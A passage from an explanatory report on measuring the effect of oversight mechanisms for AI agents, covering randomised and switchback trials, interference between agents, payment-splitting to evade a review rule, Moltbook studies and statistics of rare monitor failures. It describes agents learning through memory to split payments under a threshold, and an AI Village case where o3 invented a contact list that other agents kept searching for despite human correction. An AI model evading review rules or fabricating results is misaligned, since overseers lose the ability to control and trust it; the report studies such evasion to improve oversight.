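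Medical researchers call this immortal time bias, because a patient has to survive long enough to receive a treatment before counting as treated. The resulting success rates can mislead. All 43 tasks listed under the rule against long tasks succeeded, but Deng switched that rule off because tasks of more than 15 steps succeed 97.4 percent of the time anyway. The exploration rule, which Deng calls the most valuable, has a success rate of 98.6 percent over 146 tasks, but this figure is open to the same bias.

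Deng could make a fairer comparison with the existing records by replaying the final version of the rules on the 101 earlier tasks and selecting those in which a rule would have fired. Up to the first warning, tasks in both periods ran without interference from Governor, so the same test would select similar tasks from each. This would remove the bias from early failures, but not the effect of changes from week to week.

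### Randomising within the same weeks

Deng recommends a randomised trial with a concurrent control group, which would give stronger evidence. The software would turn Governor on or off at random, with equal probability, for each new task. Weekend tasks, clearer requests and unannounced changes to the model would then affect both groups about equally, and any remaining imbalance would be due to chance.

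If the true success rates were 88.1 and 94.3 percent, such a trial would need about 325 tasks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 62 tasks a day, the total of 650 would take about 11 days, three more than the original study took.

The software could also wait until a rule is about to fire, then choose at random, with equal odds, whether to give the warning. Every task in the comparison would have lasted long enough for the rule to apply, which removes the immortal time bias. The comparison would also leave out tasks that never trigger one of Governor's rules, which provide no evidence about the effect of its warnings.

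Running two groups at the same time isn't enough to measure a mechanism's effect unless assignment to them is random. Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions had this weakness, because users may have chosen their own mode.

### Who and what enters the trial

Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't correct for which people or tasks enter the trial. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem when it repeated a study of how AI tools affect programmers' speed (METR, 2026). Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

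The second study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI:

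- Some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.
- Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI on it, and one developer finished none of these tasks.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. The average saving is 24 percent. If the developer withholds the two tasks that benefit most from the trial, even perfect randomisation will yield a saving of 10 percent. That result has high internal validity for the eight tasks but understates the saving across all ten.

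Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because developers drop them after random assignment. If developers abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable, and the trial loses internal validity as well.

METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and found a speedup of about 20 percent. It deliberately used values that favour a large speedup, to explore how much selection could matter, so the figure isn't a best estimate.

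Each remedy METR considers has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more developers to comply, but they cost more per hour. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks stops them from withholding any, but the tasks are then no longer their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing makes them less selective about which tasks they include, but more developers may refuse to join, and the trial becomes less precise.

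The payments company would face the same problem if it let department heads choose which agents entered a trial of the review step. Heads with urgent orders would keep their agents out, and the trial would understate the harm caused by delays. Choosing at random from all 200 agents would avoid this, provided nobody could withdraw an agent or redirect its purchases afterwards.

### When agents share a reviewer

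Even a trial with perfect randomisation and no dropouts can give the wrong forecast. Suppose the payments company's business has grown, and the rule would now send one reviewer 100 payments a day, ten of them improper. The company first applies the rule to a random half of its agents, so the reviewer gets only 50 payments a day, has time to check each one properly and catches 90 percent of the improper ones. When the company extends the rule to all agents, the reviewer has to hurry and catches only 60 percent.

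| | Requests a day | Improper | Share caught | Improper payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with half the agents | 50 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Forecast for all agents | 100 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Actual result for all agents | 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The trial overstates the effect of full adoption by half. The 90 percent is a correct estimate of how well the rule works when it covers half the agents, so running the trial longer would only make that estimate more precise.

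This is a form of interference, in which applying a mechanism to one agent changes outcomes for others. It can also affect the comparison group. If the same reviewer normally spot-checks payments by agents the rule doesn't cover, the new requests leave less time for those checks. More improper payments then get through in the comparison group, which makes the rule look even more effective than it is.

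Coordination mechanisms are especially prone to interference because agents often compete for a fixed resource. For example, 20 agents might share 100 hours of computing time, five hours each. In a trial, ten of them get a better bidding tool and win six hours each, which leaves four for each of the others. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of two hours per agent, but once all 20 have the tool, each is back to five hours with no gain.

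Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of booking sites. When rooms are scarce, nearly every room gets booked, so making the site more attractive barely changes total bookings. But in a trial where only some customers see the improvement, those customers book more rooms and leave fewer for the rest. The trial overstates the benefit because customers with the improvement face less competition than they would after a full launch, and customers without it face more than they would if no one had it.

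The paper proves this for improvements in markets with an extreme shortage on one side, but gives no general guarantee about the direction of the error. Interference can also make a benefit look smaller. In the AI Village, when one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others often did the same. If reminders sent to half the agents kept them working, the other half might keep working too, and comparing the halves would understate the reminders' effect.

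### Randomising whole groups

One remedy is to put agents that affect one another in the same group and randomise by group. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) tested this on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search, then ran two kinds of trial at once. In a quarter of the groups, they assigned each listing separately to a higher or lower guest fee. In the rest, they gave every listing in a group the same fee level.

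In the trial that assigned listings separately, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing (the paper rescales its figures to keep the real numbers confidential). By comparing the two trials, Holtz and colleagues estimated that 32.6 percent of this apparent reduction was due to interference. When a guest switches from a listing with a higher fee to a similar one with a lower fee, one group loses a booking and the other gains one, but Airbnb's total stays the same. The true share may be higher, since guests could still switch between groups even in the other trial.

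In a second experiment, Airbnb changed the prices it suggested to hosts, who were free to ignore them. Interference appeared to account for 54 percent of the effect, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out chance. The effect of a mechanism such as Governor, which only advises the agent, would be similarly hard to measure, because the cases in which the agent ignores the advice dilute it.

The payments company could use this design if it had ten offices, each with 20 agents and its own reviewer. It would apply the rule to every agent in five randomly chosen offices. Reviewers there would face the full workload, so the trial would measure the 60 percent catch rate.

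The price is precision. Agents in one office deal with the same suppliers and staff, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated agents. If ρ is the correlation between agents in the same office, then

effective number of agents = 200 / (1 + 19ρ)

The 200 agents provide as much information as about 103 independent ones when ρ is 0.05, and about 42 when ρ is 0.2. Holtz and colleagues also point out practical difficulties, since someone has to identify suitable groups and most companies' testing software can't randomise them.

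Grouping also fails if the groups aren't really separate. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, it removed much of the bias when each kind of customer strongly preferred one group of listings, but little when customers liked both groups equally. If all ten offices sent their payments to one central team of reviewers, the original problem would return even if offices were randomised.

Sometimes the company can choose which side of a shared process to randomise. To test a new approval screen, it could show the screen for half of the agents' requests or give it to half of the reviewers. Johari and Murthy (2026) argue in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* for randomising the smaller side, although testers often prefer the larger one for its bigger sample. In their model of a booking market, randomising the scarcer side removes most of the interference bias, and the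 larger side's extra participants add little precision because the scarcer side limits the number of bookings. However, their proofs concern large markets, and a company with 200 agents and four reviewers can't learn much by giving a new screen to two of the reviewers.

### Switching the whole mechanism on and off

If one team reviews every payment, the company can instead apply the rule to all agents on some days and to none on others. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020), Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao give the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way to set fares. Drivers with the new fares would affect drivers with the old ones, so the company randomly chooses the old or new method for the whole city in each period. At the payments company, the reviewers would get all 100 requests on days with the rule, so the trial would measure the lower catch rate.

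Unlike a before-and-after study, a switchback experiment changes the mechanism many times in random order, so a steady improvement in the agents or a busy week is unlikely to be mistaken for the mechanism's effect. The order also has to stay secret, because Bojinov and colleagues assume that future assignments don't affect present outcomes. That would be false if staff knew there would be no reviews tomorrow and saved their doubtful purchases for then.

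The main difficulty is carryover, an effect that lasts into later periods. Payments held on Monday may still be waiting on Tuesday, when the rule is off. A reviewer with nothing to do on Tuesday may be unusually alert on Wednesday.

If these carryover effects last two days, the estimate uses only days when the rule had the same setting as on both previous days. Few days qualify if the company switches the rule too often, but switching too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues show that, to protect against the worst case, the company should toss a fair coin to choose the setting about once per carryover period, with longer blocks at the start and end. In a 12-day trial, it would toss the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9.

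If the coin gives on, on, off, off, the rule runs for the first six days and stops for the last six. The company compares days 3 to 6, when the rule is on, with days 9 to 12, when it is off, and discards the other four days. With only four tosses, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them come out the same, leaving the trial with no comparison.

Precision depends on the number of tosses, regardless of how many payments the company makes each day, so a useful trial may take months. In one simulated experiment by Bojinov and colleagues, with 120 periods and a carryover of two periods, the true effect was 9 and the estimate was 7.25. The p-value was 0.10, so a company using the usual 0.05 threshold would have missed a real effect. If a company doesn't know how long the carryover lasts, Bojinov and colleagues advise a trial more than 100 times as long as the carryover to distinguish between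 two candidate lengths. With a two-day carryover, the trial would last more than 200 days, and nobody would review the payments for about half of that time.

Running the experiment in several separate units can shorten it. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) analyses designs with separate coin tosses for each unit, so ten offices would provide ten times as many tosses as one office in the same period. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) extends the approach to units that also affect one another.

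None of these designs accounts for a change that lasts after the review step is turned off. If the step teaches staff to attach better invoices, they may keep doing so on days without it, and the comparison will then understate the benefit. To measure this effect, the company would have to keep the review step on in some offices and off in others for the whole trial, which would make the estimate less precise.

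## How agents and people adapt once a mechanism is live

A live trial measures an effect at the time of the trial, but a few months later the payments company's staff and agents will know which payments the $500 rule holds, and some will have changed what they do because of it. This is a feedback loop, in which a mechanism changes the behaviour it was designed to measure or restrain.

### Who adapts

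An agent can adapt through its memory. It may note that a $600 order waited until the next day while two $300 orders went through immediately, and then split its next large order. Retraining can have the same result. If the developer trains the next model on purchases that went through quickly, and many of those were split orders, the new model may split orders from the start.

Users learn which explanations reviewers accept, or find ways to avoid the review. In Claude Code, users can write standing rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and Anthropic reports that many users wrote very broad rules for convenience. Its automated monitor switches off the broadest rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach it.

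Reviewers get tired, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did within a single session. They can also come to trust the agents. A reviewer who has approved 500 good payments in a row has reason to expect the next one to be good and may check it less carefully.

Operators then revise the rule, which gives everyone else something new to adapt to. Anthropic built its monitor as an alternative to manual approval after finding that users accepted 93 percent of prompts and tended to stop paying close attention.

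### When people split their payments

The company expects the rule to stop 30 of the 60 improper payments above $500 each month. After launch, half of those 60 purchases arrive as two smaller payments each. The reviewers, who catch half of the improper payments they see, now see 30 and stop 15.

The company may not notice that it has lost half the benefit. Its reviewers find fewer improper payments than expected, which would also happen if the rule had deterred people from attempting them. Nobody checks the payments below $500, so the company cannot tell from its review records whether people are evading the rule or have been deterred by it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, in which a decision-maker sees only part of the data its own rule produces.

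Counting every improper payment can mislead in the opposite direction. The 30 split purchases become 60 small payments. With the 40 that were always small and the 15 that reviewers miss, the total is 115, more than the 100 before the rule. But there are only 85 improper purchases, and the company loses less money than before.

A random audit of small payments could reveal the splitting. If people split their purchases, about 100 of 9,060 small payments would be improper, compared with 40 of 9,000 if the rule deterred them. An audit of 300 payments would find about three improper ones in the first case and one in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. An audit of 2,000 would find about 22 in the first case and nine in the second. Searching for repeated payments to the same supplier would take less work, but would find only the kind of evasion the company had thought of.

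### Why a stable rule may not be the best one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that change what they predict. The account also applies to simple rules. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when rule θ is in force, and let J(φ, θ) be the average loss from applying rule θ to data from D(φ). For the payments company, the loss can be the number of improper purchases that go through each month.

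A rule θₛ is performatively stable if no other rule does better on the data it produces:

J(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ J(θₛ, θ) for every rule θ

A rule θₒ is performatively optimal if no other rule does better once people have adapted to each:

J(θₒ, θₒ) ≤ J(θ, θ) for every rule θ

Suppose the company is choosing between thresholds of $500 and $1,000. Of the 60 improper purchases above $500, 48 also exceed $1,000. The lower threshold delays so many ordinary orders that splitting becomes a habit, and half of the improper purchases in each range drop below $500. The higher threshold causes fewer delays. Staff split only eight of the 48 purchases, into payments between $500 and $1,000. If reviewers still catch half of the improper purchases they see, the numbers that go through are:

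| Rule in force when the data arose | $500 rule applied to those data | $1,000 rule applied to those data |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 70 | 76 |
| $500 threshold | 85 | 88 |
| $1,000 threshold | 70 | 80 |

Once people have adapted to the rule in place, the $1,000 rule lets 80 improper purchases through and the $500 rule lets 85 through. A company using the better $1,000 rule could still switch, because it would estimate from last month's records that a $500 threshold would let only 70 through. After the change, people would start splitting more purchases, and the number would rise to 85. The new records would still seem to confirm the choice, because the company would estimate from them that a $1,000 threshold would let 88 through. The $500 rule is therefore stable even though it is worse.

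*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that a stable solution can be far from optimal. They propose methods that search for the optimum directly, under conditions that make J(θ, θ) convex (bowl-shaped), so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the optimum. To use these methods, the company would need to learn how people react to thresholds other than the current one, which usually means trying them.

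Repeatedly updating a rule does not always lead to a stable one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, and that the resulting loss is then close to the minimum. Without such conditions, the rule can keep changing. Suppose staff split every improper purchase whenever the review is on. The review catches nothing, so the company drops it to save money. Staff stop splitting, the records show 60 large improper payments again, and the company brings the review back.

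*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not consider the case in which nobody deploys a model. The framework therefore does not define the effect of deployment, which corresponds to Y₁ − Y₀ in the payments example. A company could find the best threshold and still not know whether the review is worth its cost.

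### What a simulation could include

A simulation could have revealed the splitting before launch, but only if its agents chose the size of their own payments instead of receiving fixed invoices, lost something when an order was late, and remembered earlier months. Some might then have discovered splitting without being told about it. The designer could also make the reviewers' catch rate fall over time and let a simulated manager revise the threshold each month. Simulating ten revisions might take an afternoon, compared with most of a year in live deployment.

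Predicting how many purchases real staff will split would be harder, but the company may need only a rough answer. If staff split a share s of the improper purchases above $500, the $500 rule stops 30 × (1 − s) of them. The $1,000 rule stops 20 in the example. The $500 rule is therefore better only if s is below one third, and a short live trial could test whether it is.

The simulation would still miss any workaround that isn't possible in its invented world, such as having a supplier deliver now and send the invoice next year.

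### How users change the way they oversee a coding agent

The best live evidence on users comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. It grouped Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. At 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

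Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, put more weight on the extra freedom experienced users give agents and described the increase in interruptions as small.

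The interruption rate cannot show which reading is right, because it does not measure how many errors users catch. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to continue alone. Researchers could test whether oversight had weakened by repeating Anthropic's approval experiment with new and experienced users.

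Anthropic gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product requires approval by default, so some users may simply be changing a setting they never wanted. Anyone who completed 750 sessions within five months was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Following the same people over time would remove this last problem. Randomly assigning new users different default settings would show how much the default matters.

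Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of its customers' tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent of those for highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a company that tests an approval rule on short tasks may overestimate how closely people will follow it on long ones.

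### Moltbook: two studies of one society of agents

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. They can post, comment, vote and form communities. They also regularly fetch a checklist from the site and follow it.

Two large studies of the forum reach apparently opposite conclusions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents respond strongly to social rewards and enforce norms, while *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that social behaviour largely failed to emerge.

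| | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 27 January to 28 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Data | Ten public datasets, merged | Their own collection |
| Posts | 1,044,201 | 1,312,238 |
| Comments | 3.2 million | 6.7 million |
| Posts with no comments | 65.6% | 59.6% |
| Reciprocity between agents | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Main evidence on rewards | Behaviour before and after an agent's most upvoted post | Whether votes reflect what agents write |
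| Main evidence on norms | Written complaints | Downvotes and disagreement |

Both teams reported similar basic figures and found that agents rarely answered one another. They disagree mainly because they looked for different signs of social behaviour.

Feng and colleagues measured how agents respond to rewards by finding each agent's most upvoted post and calculating the share of its posts that came later. This share averaged about 60 percent for the most popular agents and about 35 percent near the middle of the ranking. If upvotes had no influence and the top post was equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share would be (n − 1) / 2n. That is 43 percent for an agent with seven posts, the average number, and close to 50 percent for a very active agent. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed this baseline.

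Even their result may have another cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90 to 32 percent when the site changed its checklist on 5 February. If upvotes also became scarcer, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early, before most of its other posts.

Of the 9,214 agents that Feng and colleagues could compare, 71 percent also moved away from the interests in their profiles after their most upvoted post. But agents' posts and comments drifted away from their profiles during their first week anyway, so time alone could explain some of the change. A randomised test would be more convincing. Researchers have given an extra upvote to randomly chosen posts on a human forum, and could do the same on Moltbook and see what the agents post next.

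The evidence on norms comes from agents' reactions to an automated token-trading scheme, which produced about 597,000 posts, or 57.2 percent of all posts in the MoltNet data. In communities unrelated to such schemes, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it, 305 of them complaints. Agents can evidently object to spam, but they made only about one complaint for every 2,000 posts from the scheme, and the study does not show that complaining reduced the spam.

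Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for signs that agents penalised bad behaviour and found few. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten authors who posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Both studies can be right, because agents sometimes stated a norm but rarely used the tools that could have enforced it. A company that wants its agents to restrain one another should not rely on complaints alone.

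### What happened when Moltbook changed its rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared archived versions of Moltbook's instructions and found six changes. They measured activity before and after each change, usually for seven days each. They conclude that hard limits change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. The Cournot market experiment was consistent with this. But two of the largest effects on Moltbook are weaker evidence than they appear.

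On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell by 88 percent, from 32.91 to 3.96. Posts barely changed, at 3.57 per agent, still above the limit of three. Other actions fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, a much larger drop than a limit of 20 comments would require. The kind of agent joining may have changed. In the MoltNet data, the token scheme produced 356,389 posts on 9 February alone, and agents that join to post tokens have little reason to comment.

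On 14 February, Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community. Such posts fell by 83 percent, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, which implies that all other posts fell by about 79 percent. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day. Judged against the other posts, the ban reduced cryptocurrency posts by about 18 percent.

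The effects of the checklist redesign around 1 March do not fit a simple division between hard limits and advice. Posts fell by 48 percent after agents received a written instruction not to post merely because time had passed. The new checklist also made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the post's author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. The study had only four days of data after the change, so either result might not have lasted.

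### Who was writing on Moltbook

Human operators may have written or prompted many of the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), another study of Moltbook, treats the forum as a society with no human users. Li (2026) disputes this in *The Moltbook Illusion*, citing security researchers at Wiz who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists also found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

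Li tried to identify human influence from how regularly an agent posted. He divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. He treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest were ambiguous. The method could not classify the 82 percent of authors who had fewer than five posts.

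These percentages are uncertain because software can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person.

A change to the checklist could have affected the scores too. On 5 February, during Li's study, Moltbook changed from checking every few hours to checking every 30 minutes. Suppose an autonomous agent posted at every check, with ten gaps of four hours followed by 40 gaps of 30 minutes. Its score would be 1.17, so the method would classify it as human-influenced.

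Li has no independent record of which posts people prompted. His main check relies on a shutdown after which every operator had to log in again. He reports in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, but in another that agents on automatic schedules did. Because these accounts conflict, the shutdown does little to support his method.

People could clearly steer Moltbook's agents, but nobody has established what share of the posts people wrote or prompted. This limits what the other studies can show. If an agent posts more after an upvote, it may have reacted to the reward, or its owner may have noticed the upvote and asked for more posts. A company studying its own agents can avoid this problem by recording whether a person or a schedule started each action.

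### Which live results expire

If people and agents keep adapting, rates measured in a live trial, such as the share of improper payments that exceed $500 or the share that reviewers catch, may be out of date by the time anyone can use them. Other findings last longer, such as evidence that agents can split payments. A record of how staff reacted to one threshold may even help the company choose the next.

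The company has to keep measuring the rates. It could leave 20 of its 200 agents, chosen at random, outside the rule and compare them with the rest. Those 20 would make only about six improper payments a month above $500, so the company should combine several months of data before judging whether the rule's effect has changed.

The company could measure its reviewers separately by adding 50 fake improper payments to their queue each month. If the reviewers catch half, the standard error of that month's catch rate is about seven percentage points. A fall from 50 to 45 percent in one month could easily be chance, but a fall to 20 percent would need attention.

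Moltbook's cryptocurrency ban would have looked like a lasting success to anyone who stopped measuring on 24 February. Cryptocurrency posts fell from 35.7 percent of the main community's posts in the week after the ban to 15.1 percent in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1 percent in the following week. Moltbook also introduced a verification puzzle and loosened its rules on following other agents on 25 February, so the rebound does not prove that agents had learned to evade the ban.

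A change in who uses a system can also look like adaptation. Anthropic found that the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The new users may have brought shorter tasks while existing users continued as before. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but a longer period is not enough to tell adaptation from a change in users. Researchers also need to follow the same users and keep their definitions constant.

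## Rare failures and the limits on live exposure

Improper payments are common enough that a few months of records can show a large change. But a failure that occurs once in several years could still ruin the company.

Suppose the company wants to replace its reviewers with an automated monitor that checks every payment. The directors' worst fear is that an agent sends most of the company's cash to a fraudster and the monitor lets the payment through. They would accept the monitor if this happened less than once in a million payments. Replaying old traffic can forecast common failures, but not ones this rare.

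### What a clean record shows

Let p be the probability that a payment causes this disaster. If payments are independent, the chance of making n payments without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this long with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

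| Payments without a disaster | Time at 10,000 a month | Upper bound on the disaster rate | Chance of at least one disaster if the true rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 120,000 | 1 year | 1 in 40,000 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 years | 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 25 years | 1 in a million | 95% |

A month without a disaster is therefore consistent with a rate 300 times the directors' limit, and the company would need 25 years without one to rule out a rate above that limit. If one disaster occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n and the time needed to almost 40 years.

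The last column shows the harm that collecting this evidence could cause. If the true rate of disaster is exactly one in a million payments, a test of 3 million payments has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one.

A long test can easily miss a rare failure. A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million payments has about a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a million payments. If ten companies each made a million payments with the same monitor, about nine of them would not see the failure.

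Measuring a safeguard's effect on such a failure takes much longer than setting an upper bound on its rate. Suppose a second monitor would cut the disaster rate from one in a million payments to one in two million. A randomised trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 91 million payments, half of them with the second monitor. The trial would take around 750 years, and about 68 disasters would occur during it.

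All these calculations assume that the agents, the monitor and the fraudsters stay the same, but in practice they change quickly. OpenAI, for example, deployed four successive ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. When the model behind its agents changes, the company can't simply add its old clean payments to the new ones, because the old ones show how a different system behaved.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

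Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, concluded that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to cover that distance.

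RAND's benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which matches RAND's figure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the researchers used failure-free miles and the binomial distribution, as the payments calculation does. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take far more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths. The study's estimate was 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars, according to the engineering publisher GlobalSpec.

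Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million autonomous miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Phil Koopman calls the RAND study dated and notes that researchers have since explored many reasons why such a calculation may not establish that a car is acceptably safe. For example, a fleet that drives only in good weather could reach 275 million miles without showing how the cars handle ice. The RAND figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as a sufficient amount of testing.

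Waiting for more evidence can also cause harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a scenario in which autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and become about 90 percent safer by 2035. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. But the scenario assumes that the first cars are 10 percent safer, and test driving can't establish a claim like that in advance. If they were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, an early launch would cause more deaths until the cars improved.

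The payments company has a similar choice. If it spends $15,000 a month on human reviews, waiting 25 years to replace them costs $4.5 million. That may be reasonable if the disaster would cost $100 million, but not if it would cost $50,000 and the company could survive it.

### Agents that fail together

The 3/n bound also assumes that payments are independent trials. Payments by agents running the same model often aren't, because an invoice that deceives one agent is likely to deceive the others.

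Suppose the 10,000 payments fall into groups of m that share circumstances, such as a supplier's unusual invoice template. As with agents in the same office, the company has to divide the number of payments by a factor that depends on the correlation ρ within each group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The month's 10,000 payments then count as only about 1,700 independent payments, and the 25-year test would take almost 150 years. If all the payments in a group succeed or fail together, the 10,000 payments count as only 100 independent trials. A month without failures could then still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 percent.

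These are rough guides, because the formula describes the variance of an average and the company would struggle to estimate ρ for a failure it has never seen. It can still ask how many different situations its clean record contains, since a million payments of the same monthly bill provide little evidence about payments to a new supplier.

Shared errors can also make a disaster larger. Suppose a new type of fake invoice reaches all 200 agents on one morning, and each has a 1 percent chance of paying it. The expected number of fraudulent payments is two whether or not the agents err independently. If their errors are independent, more than ten payments are extremely unlikely, but if they always make the same decision, there is a 1 percent chance that all 200 pay.

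*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, examines this problem. It cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Copies of a single model would probably give the same wrong answer even more often.

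This matters most when a monitor is supposed to catch an agent's mistakes. If an agent falls for a fraud once in 1,000 payments and the monitor independently misses one fraud in 1,000, both fail together once in a million payments. But if the monitor misses half the frauds that fool the agent, because the same features mislead both, they fail together once in 2,000 payments. The company can't multiply the two error rates unless it has tested the monitor on cases that fooled the agent.

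Using models from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, the live project with agents from several companies, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Another agent created an empty file with that name, and the others took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can weaken such a chain of errors but doesn't prevent it.

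### Testing dangerous cases more often

Most of the 3 million payments in a live test would be routine bills with no fraud involved. A simulation can skip most of these and concentrate on the dangerous cases. The tester then has to adjust the results, because dangerous cases are more common in the simulation than in live use.

Suppose one real payment in 10,000 is a large transfer for which a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details. If the agent and the monitor both accept 1 percent of these, the overall failure rate is one in a million. In a simulation of 10,000 payments, the company makes half of them dangerous and finds 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight equal to the real frequency of such cases divided by their frequency in the simulation:

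weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

estimated failure rate = 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

Statisticians call this importance sampling. It can also shorten a test that finds no failures. If the company simulates 300 dangerous cases and the monitor stops them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases is 1 percent. Since these cases make up one payment in 10,000, they contribute at most one failure per million payments. Establishing the same bound in live deployment would take 3 million payments without a failure.

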